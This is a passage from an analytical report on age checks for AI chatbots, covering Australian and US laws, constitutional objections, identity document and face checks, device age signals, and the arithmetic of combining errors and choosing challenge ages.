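Australia's two sets of rules treat chatbots differently. The under-16 account rule applies to services with a significant purpose of letting users interact with one another, so it excludes a chatbot that talks only to its user. eSafety has not specified an error rate for the "reasonable steps" it expects platforms to take. Platforms cannot make a government ID the only way to prove age, so face checks have a larger role than in Ofcom's plan for age checks at 16.

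The second set does cover chatbots, including AI companions. These industry codes, which eSafety registered in September 2025, took effect on 9 March 2026. They aim to keep under-18s away from pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and require age assurance where a service carries a high risk of providing such material. Photo ID, face estimation, credit cards and digital identity can all qualify. A companion app can avoid the check by preventing its chatbot from producing such material. That option would suit a homework helper better than a romantic companion service.

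### The United States

American law varies by state. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to remind minors regularly that they are talking to software and to take measures against sexually explicit images. These duties apply only to users the company knows are minors, and the law does not require it to check ages. A company that checks ages carefully therefore takes on more duties than one that doesn't check. A California child-safety package followed in September 2026.

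New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, S 9051, in June 2026. It bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The ban depends much more on the age check than California's reminders do, because every mistake either puts the company in violation or shuts out an adult.

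Florida has asked a judge to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT. A judge who agreed would probably have to decide, without a regulator's guidance, what kind of age check would satisfy the order.

The federal GUARD Act is still a proposal. As introduced in October 2025, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age with a government ID or another commercially reasonable method that is reliable and accurate. A typed birth date would not count. It is much less clear whether a selfie would count, and the bill does not specify an acceptable error rate.

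Other bills have moved further without becoming law. The House passed a package on children's online safety in late June 2026, by an overwhelming vote according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a further bill, the SAFE KIDS Act from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, which would set federal rules for chatbot companies on child safety and privacy. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

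### The constitutional objection

Opponents of American age-check laws rely mainly on the First Amendment. An adult who has to show a document or a face before reading something lawful loses anonymity, and some will choose not to read it. Minors have free speech rights too, so a state cannot keep material from them just because it thinks the material is bad for them.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to such material and that the burden on adults was incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the strict scrutiny the challengers wanted. The Texas law accepts identity documents or transactional data, such as mortgage or employment records,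 and does not mention facial age estimation.

The ruling helps a state that wants age checks on a pornographic chatbot much more than one that wants them on ChatGPT, where most conversations are about things a 15-year-old has a right to discuss. Outside pornography, judges have been more sceptical of age checks, though not consistently. A federal judge struck down Arkansas's law requiring age checks for social media in 2025. The same year, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

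Chatbots also raise the question of whether their output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a family's lawsuit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that it was. If higher courts ruled that it is not speech, states would have more freedom to regulate chatbots. But a law restricting access would probably still raise a free speech issue, because users write their own messages and have an interest in reading the replies.

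### What ISO/IEC 27566 could add

Part 1 of the international standard ISO/IEC 27566 defines terms and describes the qualities an age assurance system should have, but it does not set a numerical threshold. Part 3, on comparing methods, has been in public draft since September 2026, so its content may still change.

Age checks are hard to compare because a bank check returns yes or no while a face estimator returns an age. The DRCF study therefore used different statistics for the two kinds of output. Testers could instead compare the pass-or-fail decisions of every method, measuring the share of minors of each age who pass and the share of adults who fail. They would still have to agree on the mix of ages and on whether people without a bank account or passport count as failures.

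A common standard for measuring errors would remove one of the better reasons for not setting a limit on them, which is that two suppliers' percentages may not be comparable. The standard would not itself set that limit, and it would bind no one unless a law or regulator adopted it. Ofcom treats certification as helpful evidence, but not as automatic compliance.

### Should regulators set a number?

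Ofcom considered setting numerical thresholds, such as 99 percent accuracy, but decided against them "at this stage", according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom publishes final version of age assurance guidance* (2025). It thought a flexible approach would best protect children in the early period of the Act.

The simplest defence of that decision is that a badly chosen threshold is worse than none. A Utah social media law, which a federal judge blocked in 2024, required age assurance to be at least 95 percent accurate. If 4 percent of a service's users are minors, software that lets everyone in is 96 percent accurate and would pass. A cap on the share of minors admitted avoids that problem, but suppliers could still meet it by testing on 13-year-olds. Companies that could do better than a fixed threshold may also stop once they meet it. And the threshold would reveal little about evasion, which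 may let in more teenagers than the software's mistakes do.

The Age Verification Providers Association, the suppliers' trade body, calls Ofcom's "highly effective" standard poorly defined in Biometric Update's *Highly effective age assurance poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA*. It wants a second, lower tier, perhaps called "broadly effective", for limits such as 13, where few children have documents. Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites* reports that Yoti also asked for a precise definition, and complained that children could easily fool some of the methods Ofcom accepts. These companies would profit from a rule that forced customers to buy better checks, but their complaint is reasonable. At a challenge age of 25, the algorithms in NIST's August 2025 results admitted between 1.9 and 52.2 percent of 17-year-olds. A service using the worst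 of them would surely fail Ofcom's test, but nobody can say what rate between the two is too high, and a service that guesses wrong faces a penalty of up to a tenth of its turnover.

Ofcom's decision not to set a single accuracy figure for every age-check method is defensible. Its decision not to set one for facial age estimation was reasonable in January 2025, when it had little evidence from real use, but is now hard to justify. NIST already measures the share of minors of each age who pass at a given threshold, so regulators have a measure they could use. New York's attorney general has proposed caps on this share, with higher caps for older teenagers, in draft rules for a separate law on addictive social media feeds. A cautious regulator could first require services to publish the rate for the software and challenge age they use, then set a limit after seeing the results.

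In its advice on a limit of 16, Ofcom judged that a challenge age of 18 would probably be too low. That judgement depends on some view of how many 15-year-olds may pass, even if Ofcom has never put a percentage on it.

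## Identity documents and device age signals compared with face checks

A face check estimates age, while a passport shows a government-recorded date of birth. The European Commission therefore prefers documents for the riskiest services, and Ofcom's assessment for a limit of 16 relies heavily on them. American legislators have turned to phones, whose owners usually entered a date of birth during setup. Both alternatives avoid estimation errors, but a document may be forged or belong to someone else, and a phone's owner may have entered a false date.

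### A document check, step by step

The user first photographs the document. For ChatGPT, OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards, depending on the country. The photograph must clearly show the name, date of birth and face, but users may cover the identity number.

Software then tests whether the document is real. It compares the layout, typefaces and security features with those of genuine documents from the same country, and looks for signs that someone has edited the picture, pasted in another face or photographed a screen. It can also check that different parts of the document agree. In a passport's two lines of machine-readable text, for example, a check digit follows the date of birth. It is the last digit of the total obtained by multiplying the six digits of the date by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 and adding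 the results. For 12 May 2008, written 080512, the total is 64 and the check digit is 4. For the same day in 2010 the check digit is 7, so software will catch a forger who changes only the year. Anyone can calculate the digit, however, so the check mainly catches misreadings and careless forgeries.

The chip in a modern passport is much harder to forge, because the issuing government signs its contents with a secret key and software can check the signature. Reading the chip usually takes an app and a phone with the right sensor. A check that works in a web browser generally has to rely on a photograph of the document, which is what OpenAI asks for.

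Next the software reads the date of birth and calculates the person's age. The check needs no challenge age, because it passes someone who turned 18 yesterday and fails someone who turns 18 tomorrow.

The last step in an ID check is to compare a live selfie with the photograph on the document, because otherwise a child could submit a parent's passport. ChatGPT users without a camera have no selfie to match, so a teenager who says they have no camera could apparently pass with someone else's ID.

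### When the selfie doesn't match

The software scores how similar the two faces are and reports a match if the score exceeds a cut-off. It can make a false match, treating two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, rejecting the document's real owner. A higher cut-off reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

Marshalkin lists the error limits in three standards. The US federal guidelines on digital identity allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and recommend that fewer than 5 percent of genuine pairs be wrongly rejected, an error called a false non-match. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies face and fingerprint readers on consumer devices, uses the same two figures. The EU's border system allows one false match in 2,000 but requires a false non-match rate below 1 percent. The best face recognition software meets all of these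 limits on benchmark photographs, with a false non-match rate below 1 percent when it is set to allow one false match in 10,000.

Document checks perform worse when ordinary users photograph their own documents. The US General Services Administration, which runs the federal government's shared login, tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document on nearly 4,000 people. One of the products that treated demographic groups most evenly still rejected 10.5 percent (±4.5 percentage points) of genuine users. Another product rejected Black participants more often than other participants. Poor document photographs probably caused some of these failures, and a user who tries again in better light may pass.

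Ageing makes it harder to match a face to an ID photograph in young people, the group that matters most for age checks. A British passport issued to a 15-year-old lasts five years, so a 19-year-old may have to match a photograph of themselves at 15.

The limits on false matches are also of little use for judging the risk from borrowed documents, because testers normally measure false matches between strangers. A 16-year-old might have a one in 10,000 chance of passing with a stranger's driving licence, but the chance is higher with an older sister's, and none of the three limits covers that case.

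### Forged documents

In 2024, 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents for $15 each and claimed to make them with neural networks. Its reporter used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. One success against one company does not establish a success rate, but it shows that the attempt required little money or skill. A service that checks only a photograph is vulnerable to such fakes because it relies on how the card looks. Reading the card's chip or asking the issuing authority avoids that reliance.

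Borrowing a document takes no technical skill. Among Australian children who kept an account on a restricted platform, at most 12 percent used someone else's ID, because that figure also includes children who used make-up tricks. Few of those platforms asked for documents at the time, so the share could rise under a stricter rule.

### Adults and teenagers without a document

In a 2021 survey for the UK government, 98 percent of people in Great Britain had photo ID, but only 91 percent had photo ID that was in date and still looked like them. The 91 percent figure matters more for an online check, because OpenAI requires a valid document and the software has to match the person's face to the photo. Recent migrants, people who have never driven or travelled abroad, and people who have just changed their name are also likely to have trouble.

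Teenagers are less likely than adults to have identity documents. According to federal figures for 2020, about 25 percent of American 16-year-olds and 45 percent of 17-year-olds held a driving licence, although some of the others had passports. Lacking documents does no harm if the minimum age is 18, because 16- and 17-year-olds should be refused anyway. But if the minimum age is 16, a document check shuts out eligible teenagers who have no documents, most of whom would also fail a face check.

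### The Discord leak

Leaked identity documents also do more damage than leaked selfies. In October 2025 Discord announced that intruders had accessed data held by a customer support contractor and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. The attackers claimed to have far more, which Discord disputed. 5CA, the contractor Discord named, denied that its own systems were involved.

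The IDs came from appeals, in which help desk staff often ask for a document and file it with the correspondence. A service can therefore accumulate passports even if its automated check deletes everything within days. Persona's seven-day limit on keeping ChatGPT users' uploads reduces the damage from a breach, but anything a user sends to support staff needs an equally strict limit.

The breach also gave lawmakers a reason to move age checks away from individual websites. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide to the state's new law by the law firm Kelley Drye, cites it as the most recent example of the security risks of site-by-site checks.

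### Proving an age without showing the document

A digital wallet is an app that stores credentials such as a driving licence, each with the issuer's digital signature. It lets the user prove their age without showing the rest of the document. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* classes wallets as a third architecture, alongside online checks for each service and checks on the user's device.

A mobile driving licence that follows the international standard can show a website that its holder is over 18 without revealing other fields, such as the name or date of birth. The issuer combines each field's value with its own random number and calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if the input changes at all. The issuer then signs the list of hashes. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone sends the signed list, the "over 18" field and that field's random number. The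 website recalculates the hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature. Without the random numbers, the website could work out the date of birth by hashing every possible date, since a century contains only about 36,500.

The phone also uses a key that never leaves its hardware to sign a new number from the website, so a copy of the credential won't work on another phone.

The signed list is the same every time the user shows it, so two websites that compare records can recognise the same visitor. The European Commission's age-verification app, first published in July 2025, avoids this by giving the user a batch of single-use proofs. Each proof contains only the fact that its owner is over the age limit. An issuer that kept a copy of each proof could still trace any that a website handed over. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this, because the phone would show that it holds a valid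 signature without revealing the signature. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first countries to sign up to test the app, which is an interim step towards the digital identity wallet that every member state has to offer by the end of 2026.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* explains that the EU's GDPR favours pseudonymous age tokens over central databases of identity documents, and that a full document check will usually be disproportionate for a low-risk service.

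However, stronger anonymity makes misuse harder to detect. If a website cannot link two proofs from the same phone, it cannot detect that one adult's phone has approved 40 accounts. An older brother can let a child in by unlocking his phone for a minute. The user also needs a document, an electronic identity or a bank account to get the first proof, so wallets help people who object to uploading an ID more than people who don't have one.

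### How a phone passes on an age

A device age signal starts with a date of birth that someone typed into an Apple or Google account. Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy* explains that adults set up the feature themselves, as do teenagers aged 13 or over who are not in a family group. For a child in a family group, a parent has to confirm the birth date and switch the feature on.

The app then asks for an age range. *AgeRangeService*, part of Apple's developer guide, shows an app submitting up to three ages and receiving the range that includes the user's age. A chatbot with ChatGPT's rules would submit 13 and 18 and receive one of three ranges (under 13, 13 to 17, or 18 and over), but never the user's date of birth.

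The user can set the phone to ask each time, always share or never share. If the user refuses, the app learns only that they declined. In places where the law requires sharing, Apple sets the feature to "always" and restricts changes.

Apple's system also reports how the age was set. *Apple iOS "confirmed" age signals are now accepted*, a notice from k-ID, a company that handles age checks for games, lists the three values used since iOS 26.5: self-declared, declared by a guardian, or "confirmed" by a stronger method such as a credit card or government ID. The website PPC Land points out that a 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date produces the same kind of answer as a verified adult, and that an app can distinguish them only by checking how the age was set.

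Google's system, still in beta, works similarly on Android. Its default brackets are 0 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 and over, and developers can replace them with up to three minimum ages of their own. Google's *Understand age signals responses* sets out four grades of evidence:

| Grade | How the user's age was established |
|---|---|
| A | The user gave it to Google, which may or may not have confirmed it |
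| B | A parent or guardian manages it |
| C | Credit card, email address, selfie, government ID or tax ID |
| D | Government ID together with a selfie, or a digital ID |

Google returns grades C and D only where the law makes age verification mandatory, as in Texas. Elsewhere, it gives grade A both to an adult who has proved their age with a digital ID and to a child who typed a false date, so a chatbot company there can't tell a proven age from one the user typed in.

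Grade C can also be based on a face check, and an app that receives it can't tell whether Google relied on a tax ID or a selfie. If a 17-year-old's selfie passes with Google, every app that requests the signal afterwards may treat them as an adult, and none has a reason to check again.

An app has to decide what to do when a user doesn't share an age signal. Where sharing is optional, Google's *Request age signals* describes a prompt that appears a few times and then stops if the user keeps declining. Where verification is mandatory and the user hasn't completed it, the app has to send them to the Play Store. In the optional regions, a sensible chatbot policy would be to treat a refusal as no information about age, since adults who value privacy and teenagers who want the adult version both have reasons to refuse.

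Apple's *Declared Age Range* warns that the data is based on what a user or parent has declared and that developers are "solely responsible" for complying with the law.

### California's signal law

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) makes device age signals compulsory from 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and the legislature amended it in September 2026 with AB 1856. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) contains the final text.

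The Act requires operating system companies to ask for the main user's birth date or age when someone sets up a device. They must then tell any app entitled to request the information whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over. For devices already in use, they must offer the same question before 1 July 2027. Distributors of open-source operating systems are exempt.

Developers must request the signal when a user downloads and launches their app, and treat it as the main evidence of age. A developer who receives a signal "shall be deemed to have actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. A company can currently avoid the duties of SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, by not asking users' ages, but from January the phone will send it their age ranges.

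If a developer holds "clear and convincing" information that a user's age differs from the one in the signal, it has to use that information instead. The text gives the example of an age that a parent has entered for a child's sub-account. It is much less clear whether the output of an age predictor would count, or a user's own statement in a chat, as when the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers told ChatGPT that they were 13.

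Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for an incorrect age signal, and no one is liable for another person's use of a shared device. The Act defines an account holder as an adult or a parent, but it doesn't require anyone to check that the person entering the information is one. It also forbids companies to prompt users to change their age information. This prevents an app from coaching teenagers to pose as adults, but it also stops a chatbot from telling an adult that the phone has the wrong birth date.

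In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that an earlier draft of AB 1856 would have made all browsers and websites collect users' ages. The final text defines an application as software that runs on a device, so a website with no app appears to fall outside the duty.

### App-store laws in other states

Texas and three other states instead require app stores to verify users' ages, not just ask for them. The stores must also get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

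| State | Start | How the age is set | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since May 2026 | The store verifies it | Appeal over the law's constitutionality |
| California | 1 January 2027 | The account holder enters it | Amended in September 2026 |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | The store verifies it | Rules unfinished, lawsuit pending |
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | The store verifies it | Only private lawsuits can enforce it |
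| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | The store verifies it | Delayed by a year |

A federal judge in Austin blocked the Texas law, SB 2420, in December 2025, comparing it to a rule that every bookshop must check every customer's age at the door. The Fifth Circuit appeals court let Texas enforce it from 28 May, and on 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Apple began checking ages in Texas in early June (Washenko, 2026, *Apple begins requiring age verification for App Store use in Texas*). The appeals court heard arguments in August, and *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026) cites an Austin American-Statesman report that the outcome may depend on how the law defines an app store.

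*Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists the duties these laws leave to developers. Developers must receive the age category and the parent's consent from the store, rate their own apps by age, and ask the store to renew consent after a significant change. Texas also requires them to delete the data immediately after use. Utah removed its attorney general's power to enforce its law, and opponents then dropped their constitutional challenge because no state official was left to sue.

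According to JD Supra's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act*, the earlier state acts apply only to accounts opened after each act's start date. Texas's act therefore doesn't require stores to check an account that a 15-year-old opened with a false age in 2024. Alabama's law also covers older accounts and gives stores until 1 October 2027 to check them.

Alabama will start enforcing its law before it has finished the rules. The attorney general, Steve Marshall, is collecting evidence until 8 January 2027, a week after enforcement begins, on questions including how to judge verification methods, how long to keep the data and how to stop minors from getting around the checks. *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026) reports that Meta, X and Snap supported the bill while Apple and Google opposed it. Each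 side preferred a law that makes someone else establish the user's age.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that Alabama's app store law puts virtually all apps behind age and consent checks, including apps for news, religion and education. Its president says in *CCIA Files Lawsuit Arguing Alabama's App Store Law Likely Violates First Amendment* (Jones, 2026) that every internet user would have to show a government ID. That is an overstatement, because the law accepts commercially available methods, and Google already accepts a selfie or a credit card. The objection to restricting virtually all apps is stronger, because minors have a right to use most apps, unlike pornography.

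Germany has chosen a milder version, in which operating systems and app stores have to build in parental controls.

### Where device signals fail

A device age signal is only as accurate as the birth date it is based on. Outside the states that require verification, that date is usually self-declared, a method that Ofcom rejects. Asking for it during phone setup instead of on a website does help in some cases. A parent who sets up a nine-year-old's first phone has little reason to lie and may not be thinking about chatbots, while a child who is asked their age on a website knows what a false answer will unlock. A 15-year-old who sets up a phone alone can lie about their age much as they could on a website.

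A parent may also enter a false birth date so that a child can use one app, without realising that this changes the age signal sent to every other app.

When a parent and child share a tablet, California's signal gives both of them the age bracket of the device's main user, so either the child is treated as an adult or the parent is treated as a child.

People can avoid the device age signal by using ChatGPT in a web browser, which doesn't require downloading an app. California's Act partly addresses this by requiring a developer that has received a signal through its app to apply it when the same user logs in on its website. But there is no signal to apply if a teenager has never installed the app or opens a separate account on a school laptop. Apple's system also requires version 26 or later of its operating systems.

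Coverage should improve. TechRepublic's *Google Plans Global Rollout of Privacy-Focused Age Signals API* (2026) reported in July that Google intended to open its system to developers worldwide later in the year. Accuracy is harder to judge because neither Apple's nor Google's guidance for developers gives an error rate. NIST can test a face estimator with photographs of people whose ages are known, but device signals have no equivalent test, because their errors depend on the ages families enter and who is using the phone. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to recruit families, confirm each child's date of birth and record which age bracket the child's devices send.

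### The three methods side by side

| | Face estimation | Identity document | Device age signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the age limit | 1.9 to 52.2% of 17-year-olds pass at T = 25, depending on the algorithm; most 18-year-olds fail | Exact date if the document is genuine; one product rejected 10.5% of genuine users | No rate published by Apple or Google |
| Who is excluded | Adults who look under 25; people without a camera | People without a valid photo ID | People on browsers or old systems, and those who refuse to share |
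| Data exposed | A selfie | Name, birth date and photograph, usually with a selfie; a wallet can reduce this to "over 18" | An age bracket, sometimes with how it was set |
| Ease of evasion | Disguise, repeated attempts or an adult's face; 1.4% of UK children reported using altered images or disguises | A borrowed or forged ID; the UK and Australian surveys give no separate rate | A false date at set-up or a web browser; no rate measured |
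| Cost to the user | A few seconds, or more if the check fails | Finding the document, photographing it and taking a selfie | Almost none after set-up |
| Legal acceptance | Accepted in the UK with a challenge age; in the EU mainly for lesser risks | Accepted in the UK, EU and Australia, but Australia forbids platforms to accept nothing else | Compulsory for apps in California from 2027; not on Ofcom's list |

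Identity documents are the only one of the three methods that can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. That precision is very valuable to a company if the law penalizes it for each minor it admits. Documents also let an adult correct a mistake made by another method.

The advantage of face estimation is that most adults don't have to show a document. With Regula's algorithm and a challenge age of 25, about seven in eight adults never upload an ID that could leak. Face estimation also works for adults who have no ID, if they look old enough.

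Device signals reach the app when a new user first opens it. A behavioural predictor has almost no data about the user at that point. A parent can also protect a child in every app by entering the child's date of birth once, without anyone photographing the child.

### How errors combine in a sequence

Services often use several methods, and the final error rate depends on how they combine the results. Suppose two checks wrongly pass shares p₁ and p₂ of minors and wrongly fail shares f₁ and f₂ of adults, and that the errors are independent.

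| Rule | Minors admitted | Adults refused |
|---|---|---|
| Passing either check is enough | p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ | f₁f₂ |
| The user must pass both | p₁p₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ |

A face check with a document check as the fallback follows the "either" rule. Regula's algorithm passes 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25 and fails 96 percent of 18-year-olds. If 5 percent of 17-year-olds could pass the document check with a borrowed or forged ID, and it rejected 10.5 percent of 18-year-olds, as in the American test, the two checks together would admit about 7.3 percent of 17-year-olds and refuse 10 percent of 18-year-olds. Requiring users to pass both checks would admit only 0.1 percent of 17-year-olds, but also fewer than 4 percent of 18-year-olds.

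Adding a fallback therefore lets in at least as many minors as the face check alone. Its purpose is to admit adults whom the face check wrongly rejects. A weak fallback can undo most of the strictness of a strict face check, since in this example two thirds of the 17-year-olds who get in use a document.

ChatGPT's sequence also follows the "either" rule, with the age predictor running first. At times the predictor misclassified 12 percent of minors as adults, so they never reached the face check. If all other minors took the face check and passed at Regula's rate for 17-year-olds, the total share treated as adults would be 12 + 88 × 0.024, or about 14.1 percent. At Yoti's rate of 6.7 percent, it would be 17.9 percent. Both totals are probably too high because younger children would pass less often and many would not try.

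A service could reduce the share of minors who get the adult version by giving it only to users whom both the predictor and the phone class as adults. If 30 percent of minors had phones that wrongly sent an adult bracket, that share would fall from 12 to 3.6 percent. Adults whose phones sent a teenage bracket would have to take a face or document check, so appeals would also increase.

The 3.6 percent figure is based on the optimistic assumption that the phone's errors and the predictor's are unrelated. A 16-year-old who set up a phone alone with a false birth date may also use ChatGPT at midnight and write like an adult. If every minor who fooled the predictor also had a phone set to 18 or over, the veto would stop none of them and the figure would stay at 12 percent.

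Under the "either" rule, the same overlap means the service admits fewer underage users. An older brother who lends his face for the selfie will often lend his passport too, so some of the teenagers who beat one check also beat the other. In the example with a face check and a document, complete overlap would reduce the share of 17-year-olds admitted from 7.3 percent to 5 percent.

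## How much error a chatbot age check can tolerate

A service can admit fewer minors by sending more adults to a second check, so the error rate it should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The harm depends on what the check controls. A companion app uses the check to keep minors out altogether, ChatGPT uses it to choose between a teenage and an adult version, and a service that offered sexual content would use it to unlock that content.

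### What each mistake costs

When a companion app's age check wrongly classifies a child as an adult, the child gets access to everything the age limit was supposed to block. The evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases, such as those in families' lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. These cases show how bad the worst outcome is, but not how often it happens or how much the chatbot contributed. Still, half of US teenagers use AI companions regularly, so even a small risk per user would affect many children. However, keeping a teenager out does less good if they move to an app that doesn't check ages.

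A false negative on the same app locks an adult out until they pass another check. Someone who talks to the same character every evening may mind this a great deal. To get back in, they have to give a selfie or a passport to a company working for the app that holds their private conversations.

The harm from a false positive on ChatGPT depends on how much the adult and teenage versions differ, and they may differ less than OpenAI's description suggests. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts on teenage accounts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The new version refused explicit sexual role play, but it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought warranted. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert.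 Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A 15-year-old mistakenly given the adult version therefore loses some protections that work and some that might not have worked. If OpenAI fixes the teenage version, such mistakes will do more harm.

An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT can still use it for work and study, so the main harm is having to give up personal data to leave it, as in the complaints that TechRadar described. A small benefit is that OpenAI shows no advertisements in the teenage version. Where an account would otherwise carry advertisements, OpenAI loses money on each adult it wrongly restricts and earns money on each minor it wrongly treats as an adult, so its own interest may favour a laxer check than the public interest does.

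The harm from wrongly admitting a minor is hardest to estimate for sexual content. OpenAI's advisers warned that erotic chat could create unhealthy emotional dependence, and The Decoder reports that employees also worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. Investors objected too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company now wants to wait for long-term research. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm done by admitting a 16-year-old to an erotic chatbot. Until someone does, it seems sensible to assume that the harm is serious, as legislators already do for pornography.

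If the check wrongly refuses an adult, they lose only one kind of lawful material and keep the rest of the product. But the proof of age is more sensitive here than anywhere else, because a leak could connect a person's name or face with an interest in sexual chat. Some adults will go without rather than provide it, and others will use a less careful site.

### A ratio, and what it implies for uncertain cases

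To choose a threshold, a service needs to decide how many adults it would send to a second check to avoid admitting one minor. It can set this ratio, *r*, without assigning a separate value to each mistake.

The ratio is easier to judge in hours. Suppose the second check takes an adult five minutes. A ratio of 30 then means that admitting one minor is as bad as wasting two and a half hours of adults' time, and a ratio of 300 means 25 hours. Most people would probably set the ratio for a companion app above 300. But if one adult in ten can't pass the second check at all and values the lost access at ten hours, the average loss per diversion rises from 5 minutes to 65, and nearly all of it falls on that tenth. Fixing the second check for those people would let a service be much stricter with everyone else.

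The ratio also decides whether OpenAI is right to default to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age. If *q* is the chance that an account belongs to a minor, the teenage version is the better choice when

*q* × *r* > 1 − *q*.

Up to a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users are under 18. If OpenAI knows nothing about an account, there is therefore roughly a 10 percent chance that it belongs to a minor, and the safer default is right if *r* is above 9. A user who gives an adult's birth date is less likely to be a minor, and if the chance is 5 percent, *r* has to be above 19.

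Since ChatGPT initially accepts an adult's birth date, OpenAI must either trust that date a good deal or think that wrongly admitting a minor is less than about 20 times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult. The Institute's test accounts stayed on the adult version after their users said they were 13, which no plausible value of *r* would explain. Even if only half of the users who say they are 13 are telling the truth, the teenage version is the better choice whenever wrongly admitting a minor is worse than wrongly restricting an adult (*r* above 1).

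### What happens to 100,000 people

Suppose that 100,000 people take a face check and 10 percent of them are minors, as on ChatGPT. On the office photographs that Hanaoka and colleagues used at NIST, Regula's algorithm with a challenge age of 25 wrongly passes 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds and sends 12.6 percent of adults to a second check. At those rates, the check admits 240 of the 10,000 minors and sends 11,340 of the 90,000 adults to a second check.

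The figure of 240 is a high estimate because it is based on every minor being 17. If the minors were spread evenly from 14 to 17, about 100 would pass at Regula's rates for each age. Poorer pictures would raise the number again. On NIST's border photographs, Regula's rate for ages 14 to 17 was 1.1 percent for boys and 3.9 percent for girls, or about 250 minors if half were girls. The figure of 11,340 is probably too low for a chatbot, whose adult users are likely to be younger than in NIST's weighting.

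Chatbots rarely give everyone a face check, however. ChatGPT and Character.AI use an age predictor first, so the people who take the face check are a much younger group. The table uses the 12 percent miss rate reported for OpenAI's predictor, and assumes that the predictor flags 10 percent of adults and that everyone it flags takes the face check. The last two columns differ only in which adults the predictor flags.

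| | Everyone takes the face check | Predictor first; flagged adults aged 18 to 20 | Predictor first; flagged adults of all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors at the face check | 10,000 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Adults at the face check | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Minors the face check admits | 240 | 211 | 211 |
| Minors the predictor misses | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Adults sent to a second check | 11,340 | 8,292 | 1,134 |

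If a predictor runs before the face check, 81,000 adults never have to take a selfie, but the number of minors who get in rises from 240 to about 1,400. Nearly all of the increase comes from minors who never reach the face check.

The face check is also much less useful in the middle column, where the flagged adults are all aged 18 to 20. It clears 708 of them and wrongly admits 211 minors, or fewer than four adults for each minor, compared with about 330 when everyone takes the check. A service with a pool like that could almost as well skip the selfie and ask for a document. The real pool must lie somewhere between the last two columns, because it will include both 45-year-olds flagged for asking about algebra late at night, who will pass the face check easily, and 19-year-old students, who almost certainly won't.

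### Choosing the challenge age

The same arithmetic can set the challenge age, *T*. If *m* is the share of minors among the people checked, the total cost of the errors is

cost(*T*) = *m* × FPR(*T*) × cost of admitting a minor + (1 − *m*) × FNR(*T*) × cost of diverting an adult,

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. The best challenge age is the one with the lowest total.

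The table applies this to Regula's algorithm, using NIST's ineffectiveness and inconvenience figures as the two error rates. It gives the weighted total of errors for 100,000 people, 10 percent of them minors, where one diverted adult counts as one unit.

| Ratio *r* | T = 22 | T = 25 | T = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,310 | 11,640 | 17,200 |
| 100 | 27,210 | 14,340 | 18,100 |
| 500 | 111,210 | 26,340 | 22,100 |

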